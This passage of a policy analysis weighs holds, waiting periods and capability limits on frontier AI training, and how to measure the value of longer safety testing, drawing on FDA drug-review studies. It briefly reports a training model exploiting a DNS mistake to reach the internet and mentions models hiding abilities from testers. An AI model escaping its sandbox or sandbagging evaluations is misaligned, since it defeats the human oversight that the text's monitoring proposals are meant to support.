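| Use of each new Anthropic frontier model to build more capable ones | Announced 30 November | 14 days per model | To give people time to study the model |

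The September pause followed an incident on the 20th, when a research model in training exploited a mistake in the setup of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and got limited access to the internet. OpenAI has since built a "Control Room" that can cut off a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, according to IT之家. The cut-off is built into the systems that run the models, so it doesn't depend on each research team writing its own.

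KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra eight days after the incident because its own researchers had raised safety concerns. OpenAI said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour.

The same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, like those engineers write for aircraft and nuclear plants. OpenAI admits that it can't yet make one that rigorous. The proposal would still change the default, because a developer with an unfinished test would have to stop the run unless it had other evidence that continuing was safe.

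By contrast, no incident prompted Anthropic's delay. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced it on 30 November, saying the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied by January.

The company has a lot of work planned for the six weeks. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and has set up highly restricted computing clusters to make the weights harder to steal. It has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It is also improving its training data and, before adopting significant new training methods, checking whether they would make a model harder to monitor.

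Investors had heard about the delay first, through Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, the prospectus disclosed that Anthropic had "recently" decided to put off pretraining "for more than a month" to protect the weights. The post also describes an October piece in which Amodei wrote about a much longer delay. He wrote that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up a large part of a lead of several months.

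### How a waiting period slows AI research

For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research meant to make later models more capable. This waiting period is meant for recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build the next generation of AI. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Amodei calls the rule an experiment.

Amodei (2026) also wants Congress to impose a longer wait on every frontier developer. This is the fourth of five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The wait would last 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could increase it substantially. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

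The comparison makes sense because a fixed wait matters more as research speeds up. Suppose a developer needs 120 days to build each new model with the help of the last one, and can do nothing useful during any wait between models. If AI later cuts the building time to 30 days, a wait of the same length takes up a much larger share of each cycle.

| Time to build the next model | Extra time from a 14-day wait | From a 60-day wait | From a 90-day wait |
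|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 12% | 50% | 75% |
| 30 days | 47% | 200% | 300% |

A 90-day wait allows only about four generations a year in which each model helps build the next, however fast AI becomes. In practice, the slowdown would be smaller than in the table because researchers would keep working with older models during the wait.

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates how much smaller. Eli Lifland used the AI progress model of the AI Futures Project, where he works, to compare dates for two milestones: an AI system that fully automates AI research, and one that can do nearly all white-collar work. The figures are medians of very wide ranges.

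| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

In the model, Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers keep improving their methods during those six weeks, so they can make up most of the lost time. A waiting period, by contrast, slows the research itself, and does so again with each new model.

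The estimates for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement, which Lifland calls generous. Amodei's wording covers only a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities". A developer could therefore divide one big improvement into ten small ones and argue that none of them was significant.

A separate waiting period for each saved checkpoint would close that gap. The developer could always use a checkpoint whose wait had ended, so under a 60-day rule its research would run on AI that was at least 60 days old. Someone would have to record every checkpoint and verify which one each research job used, which is much more work than watching for an occasional major model.

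### Limits that depend on monitoring

A waiting period ends on a set date even if nobody has learned anything. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits that would end only when safety work reaches a milestone. Under the plan in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 22 November 2026), developers would measure progress mainly by perplexity.

OpenAI tracks the logarithm of perplexity on text that it keeps out of training. If *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the *i*th token that actually came next, the score over *N* tokens is

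−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, where a lower score means better predictions. OpenAI saw major new abilities in hacking and mathematics below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 began answering mathematical questions that had been open for years. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, a drop from 0.99 to 0.76 means the typical probability assigned to the correct next token rose from 37% to 47%.

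That is a small change for such a large difference in ability, and nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Pachocki expects more abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but he doesn't know which ones and warns that OpenAI may not be testing for them. His best argument for a limit is that a developer can stop at a set score even if it hasn't thought of every danger it should test for.

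Developers would agree not to pass the first limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Further limits would follow. Brockman and chief executive Sam Altman backed the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

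Pachocki himself lists several weaknesses of perplexity as a legal limit, according to Mint's *Explained*. Companies measure it on different text, so their scores aren't comparable. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief makes the same point. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, and as models get near it, smaller improvements in the score will mean bigger gains in ability. The score also misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, so a company just short of the limit could switch entirely from pretraining to reinforcement learning and build a much more dangerous model without breaking the agreement.

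Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, still considers perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures. He quotes a METR employee who thinks it is much better than compute alone, because a large part of the recent acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently.

| Proposal | Length | What starts it | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own rule | 14 days | The end of training for a model that advances the frontier | Alignment, security and safety work |
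| Amodei's proposed law | 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend | A frontier model with significantly greater capabilities | Any use other than making future frontier models more capable |
| AI Futures Project | Longer than 60 to 90 days | Every incremental improvement, in its estimates | Uses other than AI research |
| Pachocki's limits | Until monitoring reaches a milestone | Reaching an agreed score | Models short of the limit |

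Amodei's fifth principle, which resembles Pachocki's plan, would block the training or deployment of models past certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. Lifland thinks a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research is more promising. A cap doesn't require anyone to judge whether a model is safe, and he thinks today's science can't settle that question without disputed judgement calls.

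### Lost benefits and lost lead

Holding a model back does the most serious harm to the people it would have helped. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease that researchers cured only a few years later. If AI brings such cures forward, people would die because of a general one-year delay, and the disaster it was meant to prevent might never have happened anyway.

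This is a strong argument against long delays to all AI progress, but a weaker one against holding back a single model. People can keep using the previous model, so they only lose the improvement while the new one is held back. They lose even less during a waiting period, when the developer doesn't use the new model to build a better one but others, such as biologists, can use it from the first day.

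Companies also lose money when they delay a model. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that safety measures could reduce its revenue. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its delay, but this is weak evidence that investors expected the delay to cost little because, as Tech Trenches notes, index funds had to buy the stock that day.

A careful company may also lose its lead to a less careful one, and the public would then face the same capability from a developer that had tested it less. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was putting off its next training run. A law could address competition among American companies by applying to all of them, which is partly why OpenAI wants shared rules.

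A US law can't bind Chinese developers. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Holding a model back for six weeks would use up roughly 12% to 23% of that lead. By Lifland's estimates, a 60-to-90-day waiting period would delay the automation of white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. That would use up between 29% and 83% of the lead if Chinese developers didn't slow down as well. American companies could therefore hold a model back briefly and keep most of their lead, but a long waiting period could use up most of it.

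Chinese developers might slow down too, if part of their progress comes from studying American models. Amodei also supports export controls on chips, which would slow those developers directly. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, believes the American lead is larger than Amodei says, especially if the question is whether China would go on to advance the frontier by itself.

### Whether anyone can check

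Nobody outside Anthropic saw its original November date or will see the day pretraining starts, so Tech Trenches concludes that the public cannot confirm the delay. Anthropic also decides when its security is good enough to end the delay. During the 14-day wait, the company decides what counts as forbidden capabilities research and what counts as permitted safety research, and plenty of work is both. A tool that finds mistakes in training code, for example, makes training safer and faster.

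The prospectus is a partial answer, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk, and even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did move something. Embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside the company, could provide a better answer by comparing the list of models with the records of which research jobs used them. A large pretraining run would also be hard to hide from someone who could see what the chips were doing.

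Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. Under OpenAI's November agreements, Apollo Research will place a team of six inside the company for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the arrangement but says it falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. Apollo will assess whether models could work against their developers, so enforcing holds would have to be added to an evaluator's job.

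The lack of outside checks is a good reason not to count a company's announcement as proof of a delay, but it doesn't show that such checks are impossible.

### Who should decide

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei's plan depends too heavily on the regulator. In his view, Amodei spends pages on how to make AI trustworthy and none on how to make the officials who could shut it down trustworthy. Le Pogam also expects large companies with many lawyers to write the rules and then use them to keep newcomers out.

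Officials could misuse a power to block models, either to punish a company they disliked or to protect one they favoured. Amodei proposes a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions, but its effectiveness would depend on its appeals and deadlines. Lifland expects disputes over these decisions whatever the process, but would still rather have the government judge the risks than let companies judge their own products.

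A fixed wait gives officials less power than a safety judgement does, because everyone waits the same number of days. But the agency can extend the wait substantially, which gives officials back some of that power. Congress could set a maximum extension and require the agency to publish its reasons for extending.

A waiting period would burden newcomers less than expensive audits would. In Anthropic's version, the wait applies only to models that advance the frontier, so it would most affect whoever is ahead, while a company still catching up could use its new models immediately.

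### Progress that builds up during a hold

Researchers can keep preparing experiments and finding better methods during a hold, so research can build up much as chips do in a hardware overhang. If they later make up all the lost time, the hold will have hurt the company without giving the public any extra time.

Lifland estimates that delaying pretraining by 42 days would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which suggests that about 95% of the lost time is recovered. A developer that wanted only to postpone those capabilities would waste most of its effort.

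But a hold can be worthwhile without postponing anything for long. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the next model will be safer from theft from the first day of training, even if it arrives almost as soon as it would have without the hold. The hold fails if the safety work stalls while the other research continues. So outsiders judging a hold need to know what the company finished during it as well as how long it lasted.

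### Whether weeks are far too short

Lifland's main criticism is that Amodei asks for too little. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, because researchers are more than a year or two away from knowing how to align a superintelligent AI with high confidence. America's lead is much shorter than that, so he concludes the slowdown probably needs an agreement with China.

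His preferred plan is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing.

Amodei's writing partly supports this. In September he argued that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. A wait of 60 to 90 days that delayed the automation of white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months would provide 15% to 42% of that time. However, he rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei never explains why he believes companies can do this, though most of the argument depends on it.

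They disagree mainly about how long alignment will take, and no test can currently measure that. It helps to ask what a particular hold is for. Two weeks may be enough to finish a test, and six weeks to fix a known security weakness. Neither is likely to be enough to solve alignment, so a company that offers a short hold as a solution is promising too much.

### A break-even sum

For a hold on release, the developer can compare the money it gives up with the harm it expects to prevent. If the hold lasts *d* days, costs *c* dollars a day, and the possible harm is *H* dollars, it pays for itself when it cuts the chance of that harm by more than

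*d* × *c*/*H*.

Suppose a 14-day hold costs $50 million a day, or $700 million in total, and the disaster it might prevent would cause $100 billion in harm. The hold is worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of disaster by more than 0.7 percentage points, for example from 2% to below 1.3%. The table also includes a harm of $300 billion because Amodei worries that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

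| Length of hold | Cost at $50 million a day | Reduction needed, $100 billion harm | Reduction needed, $300 billion harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 days | $550 million | 0.55 points | 0.18 points |
| 14 days | $700 million | 0.70 points | 0.23 points |
| 6 weeks | $2.1 billion | 2.1 points | 0.7 points |
| 90 days | $4.5 billion | 4.5 points | 1.5 points |

A waiting period should cost less per day, because the company can sell the new model during it. If slower research costs the company $5 million a day, a 14-day wait costs $70 million, which is worth paying if the wait cuts the chance of a $100 billion harm by at least 0.07 percentage points.

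The hard part is estimating the reduction, because no AI model has yet caused $100 billion of damage and there is no record of how often it happens. The reduction also can't be larger than the starting chance. If that chance is 0.5%, even a hold that removed all of the danger would fall short of 0.7 percentage points.

One way to estimate the reduction is to multiply the steps by which a hold prevents harm. Say there is a 10% chance that the model has a serious flaw, and two more weeks of testing raise the chance of finding it from 50% to 80%. If the testers find the flaw, the developer has a 75% chance of fixing it. If the flaw stays in the model, it has a 20% chance of causing the $100 billion harm. The reduction is

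0.10 × 0.30 × 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.0045,

or 0.45 points, so the hold isn't worth its cost. But if the chance of a flaw is 20% instead of 10%, the reduction doubles to 0.9 points and the hold is worth it. Nobody knows any of these four numbers to within a factor of two. The 30-point gain from longer testing is especially uncertain without an experiment that compares short and long test windows.

The reduction also depends on what other companies do. If there is a 50% chance that a rival's model would cause the same damage anyway, the reduction halves, from 0.9 points back to 0.45.

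The daily cost of delay is also uncertain. Some customers will wait and buy the model two weeks later, so the company loses less than its daily sales. But daily sales don't include everything users lose, since many would have paid more than the price.

The break-even point is much higher for the company than for everyone else. If a developer would bear only 1% of the $100 billion harm, through lawsuits and lost business, its expected saving is a hundredth as large. The same 14-day hold would then make financial sense for the developer only if it reduced the probability of the harm by at least 70 percentage points. Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, which would raise the developer's share, but a disaster of that size could bankrupt the company long before it had paid for the damage.

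## Measuring whether delay raised cost or risk

In the last break-even example, two more weeks of testing raised the chance of finding a serious flaw from 50% to 80%. Both figures were guesses, because nobody seems to have measured what extra testing time achieves. Developers and evaluators could measure it, but they would first have to agree on what to count and would need records that mostly don't exist or aren't public.

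### What to count

| Outcome | How to count it | What is public now |
|---|---|---|
| Serious findings made only after release | Faults that no tester had reported by release day and that came to light within, say, 180 days | Scattered incident reports and a few late test results |
| Days from first checkpoint to first finding | Days from the first saved version that testers could have used to the first serious fault they report | Access dates for some models, but rarely the dates of findings |
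| Cost per finding | The whole cost of a test divided by the serious faults it finds | Prices for running public benchmarks, but not developers' own bills |
| Cost of repair | Staff time, computing and retesting for each fix | Almost nothing |

A model with 100 million users will have more late findings than an equally faulty model with 100,000, so anyone comparing models needs to know how many people used each one. The evaluator should also define "serious" in writing before the test, so that the developer can't later decide that an embarrassing fault was minor.

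These counts also depend on companies reporting what goes wrong. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and co-authors think California still has to make sure its government gets enough information about serious incidents.

If testers find nothing in a model, it has no "days to first finding". Leaving such models out makes testing look faster than it is, just as leaving out missed problems shortens the expected detection lag. A safer measure is the share of all models with a serious finding by day 10, day 20 and so on.

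A test's cost per finding is lowest when the model has many faults. A $100,000 test that finds four faults costs $25,000 per fault, while the same test of a safe model finds nothing, so the money appears wasted. A developer deciding whether to extend a test needs to know the cost of the next finding. If ten more days cost $60,000 and reveal two more faults, each costs $30,000 to find, which the developer can compare with the cost of finding and repairing it after release.

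### Why a simple comparison misleads

Comparing models that had long test windows with models that had short ones can mislead, because developers may give more time to the models that worry them most. Suppose each flawed model has one serious flaw, which a short window misses 40% of the time and a long one misses 20% of the time.

| | Short window | Long window |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 50 | 50 |
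| Models with a serious flaw | 5 | 20 |
| Flaws found before release | 3 | 16 |
| Flaws missed | 2 | 4 |

Long testing windows halved the miss rate, but the models that had them still cause twice as many problems after release because they had four times as many flaws to find. Comparing only the number of problems would therefore make long windows seem harmful.

Counting the flaws found before release leads to the opposite error, overstating the benefit of extra testing time. Testers found 16 of 20 flaws in the long windows and only three flaws in the short ones. But they would have found 12 of the same 20 in short windows, so the extra time accounts for only four findings.

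Longer tests also find more faults, even when the models are equally dangerous. If a government ranked models by the number of known faults, the most thoroughly tested model could look like the worst, and developers would have a reason to keep tests short.

With real models, nobody knows how many flaws there were to begin with. If users discover only half of the flaws that testing missed, the apparent miss rates fall to 25% for the short window and 11% for the long one, both lower than the true rates.

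Researchers can remove some of the bias by comparing models that seemed equally risky before testing. To do this, they need a record of how risky the developer thought each model was when choosing the testing window. A rating written after the test is much less useful because the results will have influenced it.

### How many models a comparison needs

Even a fair comparison needs a lot of models. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two miss rates, the number needed in each group is roughly

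(1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 is for the usual 5% significance level. The 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For miss rates of 20% and 40%, the study needs 7.84 × 0.40/0.04, or about 80 models in each group. For 20% and 30%, it needs about 290 in each group.

Only models with a serious flaw count toward the sample, because testers can't miss a flaw in a model that has none. If one model in four has such a flaw, each group needs about 320 models to include about 80 flawed ones. The documented test windows cover only 17 models in three and a half years, so waiting for more releases won't settle the question.

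Testing every model under both windows requires fewer models than testing a separate group under each, because differences between models no longer affect the comparison. If the long window catches every flawed model the short one does, plus others, about 37 flawed models would be enough in total, instead of 160. If the two windows' misses are unrelated, the total is about 84.

Researchers could also count faults instead of models. Ten models with 16 faults each would give 160 faults, but a team that is bad at finding one fault in a model may be bad at finding the others too, so the 160 faults would provide less information than 160 separate models.

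### Randomly assigned test windows

The best design gives several evaluators the same model and lets chance decide how long each one has. It could work like this:

1. The developer and the evaluators write down what counts as a serious finding and how they will analyse the results.
2. They pair teams of similar skill. A coin toss gives one team in each pair five days and the other 20, and the teams learn their deadlines before they start planning.
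3. The teams work without sharing notes.
4. Judges who don't know which team had longer check each finding and decide which reports describe the same fault.
5. On the next model, the teams in each pair swap windows, so that a difference in skill doesn't look like an effect of time.

This can be done without reducing safety testing if the developer waits for the 20-day team to finish before releasing the model. The model would then be tested for longer than most recent models have been, and the five-day team's test would be extra.

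The same design can compare time with computing power. One team could have five days at 200 runs a day, a second five days at 400, a third 20 days at 200 and a fourth 20 days at 400. If doubling the daily cap on runs brings the five-day team's results close to those of the 20-day teams, developers could shorten test windows by raising their caps. Doubling the cap probably wouldn't do this, because most of the time in the 20-day plan described earlier went on work that more runs can't speed up.

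Few organisations can test a frontier model well, and a developer may not want to give four of them access to an unreleased one. They could instead test an older model in which the developer has planted faults. The researchers would then know how many planted faults each team missed, although these may be easier to find than natural ones.

### What one long test can reveal

A single long test can provide some of the same information if the team records the day it finds each fault. Suppose a team has found no faults by day 5, two by day 10, nine by day 15 and 12 by day 20. Three of the 12 came in the last five days, so there are probably more to find.

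A five-day test might still have found something. In the 20-day plan, the main runs don't start until day ten, but a team that knew it had only five days would start testing much sooner. The daily record is therefore better for deciding whether to extend a test than for predicting what a shorter one would find. Several days without findings are also ambiguous, because the team may have run out of ideas while the model still has faults.

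Retesting a model after release shows more directly what a short test missed. An evaluator that had five days before release could spend another 15 days on the same version afterwards and count the new serious findings. Researchers should choose models for retesting at random, or the sample will consist mostly of models that someone already suspects. The result comes too late to protect the first users, but it can improve the next test and the current model's safeguards.

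The evaluator needs continued access to the version it tested. Charnock and colleagues recommend that access continue after a newer version replaces the model, so that others can repeat the test. This also makes it harder for a developer to publish only favorable runs.

### Measuring the price of testing

To learn whether waiting makes testing more expensive, someone should run the same tasks every quarter on a fixed model and on the newest one, and record the two costs separately.

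Providers eventually withdraw old models, so before the fixed model disappears, the tester runs it and its replacement in the same quarter. Suppose the old model costs $40,000 and the replacement costs $50,000. If the replacement costs $45,000 in the next quarter, the price has fallen by 10%, and applying that fall to the old model's $40,000 continues the series at $36,000. Without the overlapping quarter, the price would appear to have risen from $40,000 to $45,000.

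Once the newest model easily finishes every task, the tester also needs to separately track, over time, the cost of a test that still challenges the newest model, including the cost of building new tasks.

### Estimating the faults that everyone missed

If two teams test the same model separately, the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of how many faults both missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and count how many of the next catch have marks.

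Suppose team A finds 12 faults and team B finds 10, with six in common. Team A found six of team B's 10, so it seems to catch about 60% of all faults. If its 12 findings are 60% of the total, there are about 20 faults. The general formula is

*N* = *ab*/*c*,

where *a* and *b* are the numbers each team found and *c* is the number both found. Here *N* = 12 × 10/6 = 20. Together the teams found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different faults, so they missed about four.

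The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. A standard correction for small samples lowers it slightly to 19.4, with a margin of error of about six. The teams have already found 16, so the true number is probably between 16 and 25, and they may have missed up to nine.

The method assumes that the teams' findings are independent, meaning that team B is equally likely to find a fault whether or not team A finds it. In practice, some faults are easy for everybody to find and others are hard for everybody, so the overlap is too large and the estimate too low. If the model had ten more faults that neither team's tools could detect, the teams' reports would be the same. The formula would still give 20 faults when there were 30, and the teams would have missed 14 instead of four.

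The same problem arises if a model deliberately hides an ability or the teams share notes. If the teams had nine findings in common instead of six, the estimate would be 13.3 faults, barely more than the 13 they would have found.

The estimate is biased upward instead if the teams divide the work. If team A concentrates on hacking and team B on biology, they might have only three findings in common, and the estimate would rise to 40. False alarms also inflate the estimate, because the other team is unlikely to report the same nonexistent fault. If two of team A's unmatched findings were false, removing them would lower the estimate from 20 to about 17.

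When two evaluators use similar prompts and benchmarks, the estimate of missed faults is best treated as a minimum. Even so, a developer that learns its testers probably missed at least four faults has a good reason to keep testing. Giving team A the long testing window and team B the short one also produces a rough miss rate for each, 40% for A and 50% for B in this example, without waiting for users to find the remaining faults.

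### Drugs approved just before a deadline

The closest evidence comes from medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews new drugs before companies can sell them. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees towards the reviews and the FDA has to review nine out of ten applications by a deadline. The deadline was six months for priority drugs and 12 months for the rest. In 1997 the 12-month deadline became ten months. The FDA could lose tens of millions of dollars if it missed its targets.

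*Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) linked drug approvals made shortly before FDA review deadlines with later safety problems. The FDA then pointed out mistakes in the data. Carpenter acknowledged mistakes but said the FDA's own records also contained errors, and he stood by the conclusion, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. In the revised figures, 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005 had a 15% chance of a severe safety problem. That is only about 13 drugs, so correcting a few records could change the result considerably.

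A later, longer study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), first examined when the FDA approved 1,034 drugs between 1950 and 2008. It reports that for priority drugs under the new law, the monthly approval rate rose eightfold between the fourth and sixth months, then fell nearly twelvefold by the eighth. When the limit for other drugs moved from 12 months to ten, a surge in approvals appeared in the tenth month. This is hard to explain without the deadline.

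They then compared what happened to 337 of the drugs after approval. The figures below compare drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at any other time.

| Later event | Odds compared with other drugs | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| New boxed warning, the FDA's most serious kind | 3.27 times | Yes |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.92 times | Yes |
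| Withdrawal of one form or dose of the drug | 1.54 times | No |

Odds aren't the same as probabilities, so if 10% of other drugs later received a boxed warning, odds 3.27 times as high would mean a rate of about 27%, not 33%. The comparison accounted for the disease, the year of submission, priority status, the number of earlier drugs for the disease and the company's experience.

Carpenter and colleagues suggest that the damage happens at the end of a review, when the FDA finalizes the label and decides how to warn doctors about risks. Their evidence from advisory committees supports this account, but they offer it only as a possible explanation.

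### The dispute over the drug studies

Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reply in *Time Enough for Safety* that the 2012 study contained clear errors and left out obvious differences between the drugs. After cleaning the data and allowing for those differences, they found the link "neither robust nor statistically significant". Nardinelli is an FDA official, so he had a reason to defend the agency, but Carpenter also had a reason to defend his earlier work. Safety withdrawals are rare, so there could be a real effect even though the result isn't significant, but the figure of 6.92 can't be accepted without question.

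A related objection is that more time might not have helped. *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017) found that priority drugs and drugs that already had a boxed warning at approval were more likely to have serious problems later. Other easily quantified information available during the review generally didn't predict these problems. But reviewers with more time might look for things that aren't easy to quantify.

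Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, in *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, found no significant change in the rate of boxed warnings after the 1992 law. This is compatible with Carpenter's finding, because the law introduced both deadlines and fees that paid for more reviewers. Better staffing could have made most reviews safer while the deadlines made a few worse, and comparing the years before and after the law can't separate these effects.

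Later work with other data favours Carpenter. *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017) covers 222 drugs approved between 2001 and 2010, of which 32% had a later safety event. Approval near the deadline was again associated with a higher rate of events, about 1.9 times as high. Yet drugs reviewed in under 200 days had fewer events than the rest. Perhaps easy cases were approved quickly, while difficult ones took until close to the deadline. If so, a short review isn't necessarily a bad one, and the difficulty of the drugs explains some of the difference in safety events.

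*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) avoids part of this problem by studying surges in drug approvals in December, at the end of each month and before national holidays, none of which were official deadlines. In the United States, 15% of approvals came in December, compared with the 8% expected from an even spread. Chinese, Japanese and South Korean approvals surged before Lunar New Year, while American and European ones didn't.

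Drugs approved in these December surges were associated with more hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths, especially when the December was unusually busy. Cohen and colleagues found no sign that December drugs were harder to review or that companies had timed their applications to arrive then. The calendar date of an approval is less related to how hard a drug is to review than the number of months the review has taken, so this is better evidence that rushing does harm. But the study was not an experiment, and the number of side effects reported depends partly on how many people take a drug.

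They estimate that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year, but they couldn't measure how many patients benefited from getting the drugs sooner. The net effect on health could therefore be good or bad.

### What applies to AI models

The drug studies suggest checking whether decisions in AI testing bunch up just before a deadline, and whether the last steps of a review suffer most. In the five-day test plan described earlier, those steps were reporting, fixing and retesting. Cohen and colleagues propose a "holding tank", in which some drugs approved in busy periods get another review before the final go-ahead. A developer could likewise order a second test of any model whose evaluators finished just before a fixed release date.

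The size of the effect in these drug studies doesn't apply to AI testing. A drug approved in the sixth month has had more review than one approved in the fourth, so the studies measure the harm from rushing at the end of a review. An AI evaluator with five days has little time from the start. The FDA can also refuse approval, whereas most AI evaluators only advise the company that built the model.

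A drug's formula stays the same after approval, but developers keep updating AI models. An AI model can also do much harm to the public before release, which a drug can't do before approval.

Researchers can follow a drug for years, but a developer may replace an AI model within months. Among the 222 drugs, the median time to the first safety event was 4.2 years. The shorter follow-up for AI models gives researchers some answers sooner, but slow-developing harms may appear only after the developer has replaced the model.

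### Changes that could serve as experiments

A natural experiment is a change that wasn't made for research but lets researchers compare similar cases. Anthropic's 14-day wait before a new model helps build more capable ones is a promising example, because the company can count the serious findings made during the wait. Without the rule, some of those findings would have come after the model had begun that work. Timing also matters, because if every serious finding came in the first five days, the other nine may have added little.

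With only a few models a year, Anthropic would need a long time to learn whether 14 days is better than seven. It could learn more by randomly choosing seven or 21 days for each model, which would keep the average at 14. Someone outside the company would need to record the findings, because a company that wants the trial to look successful can classify more findings as serious.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Comparing New York with other states won't work, because developers sell the same models everywhere and most already have to follow California's similar law. Researchers can only compare the years before and after the act takes effect, and the models are changing quickly over that time. Reports of incidents will probably also increase even if the number of incidents doesn't. Sorting incidents by when they happened rather than when they were reported would help a little.

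Illinois will require outside audits from January 2028. Companies may improve their practices in 2027 to prepare, so the comparison should start from 2026. If some companies have their first audit months before others, and the order doesn't depend on how risky they seem, researchers could compare audited companies with those still waiting. If an audit finds more broken promises than the company had admitted, the reason may be better checking rather than worse behaviour.

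Chance disruptions to testing may provide cleaner comparisons than laws. A public holiday or a server failure can shorten a test window by three days for reasons unrelated to the model. Researchers could compare what evaluators missed in shortened windows with what others missed in full ones, much as Cohen and colleagues used December. They would need many such disruptions, and someone would have to record why each window was short.

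### Records to keep from now

Nobody can reconstruct most of this information later. In the *Frontier Lag* audit, few academic papers gave the date of their tests, and only 21.2% of the full-text papers on reasoning models said whether reasoning was switched on. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist for such details. Developers and evaluators would need to record more than that:

- the date of every checkpoint, when staff began using it and when outsiders did
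- how risky the developer thought the model was before it set the test window
- the dates when the evaluator was due to get access, got it and lost it, with the reason for any change
- the hours, runs, tokens, tools and settings that each team used, and what they cost
- every serious finding, with its date and the team that made it, including duplicates and findings that later proved false
- tests that found nothing
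- the staff time and computing that went into each fix, and the result of the retest
- problems that emerged after release, with the date each one happened and the number of users at the time

The developer should also keep an unchanged copy of each version that outsiders tested. Much of this material is commercially sensitive, and details of a dangerous fault could help an attacker. A government institute or another trusted body could keep the records confidential and publish totals. It would need records from several companies in the same format, because no single developer releases enough models to show whether delay raised cost or risk.
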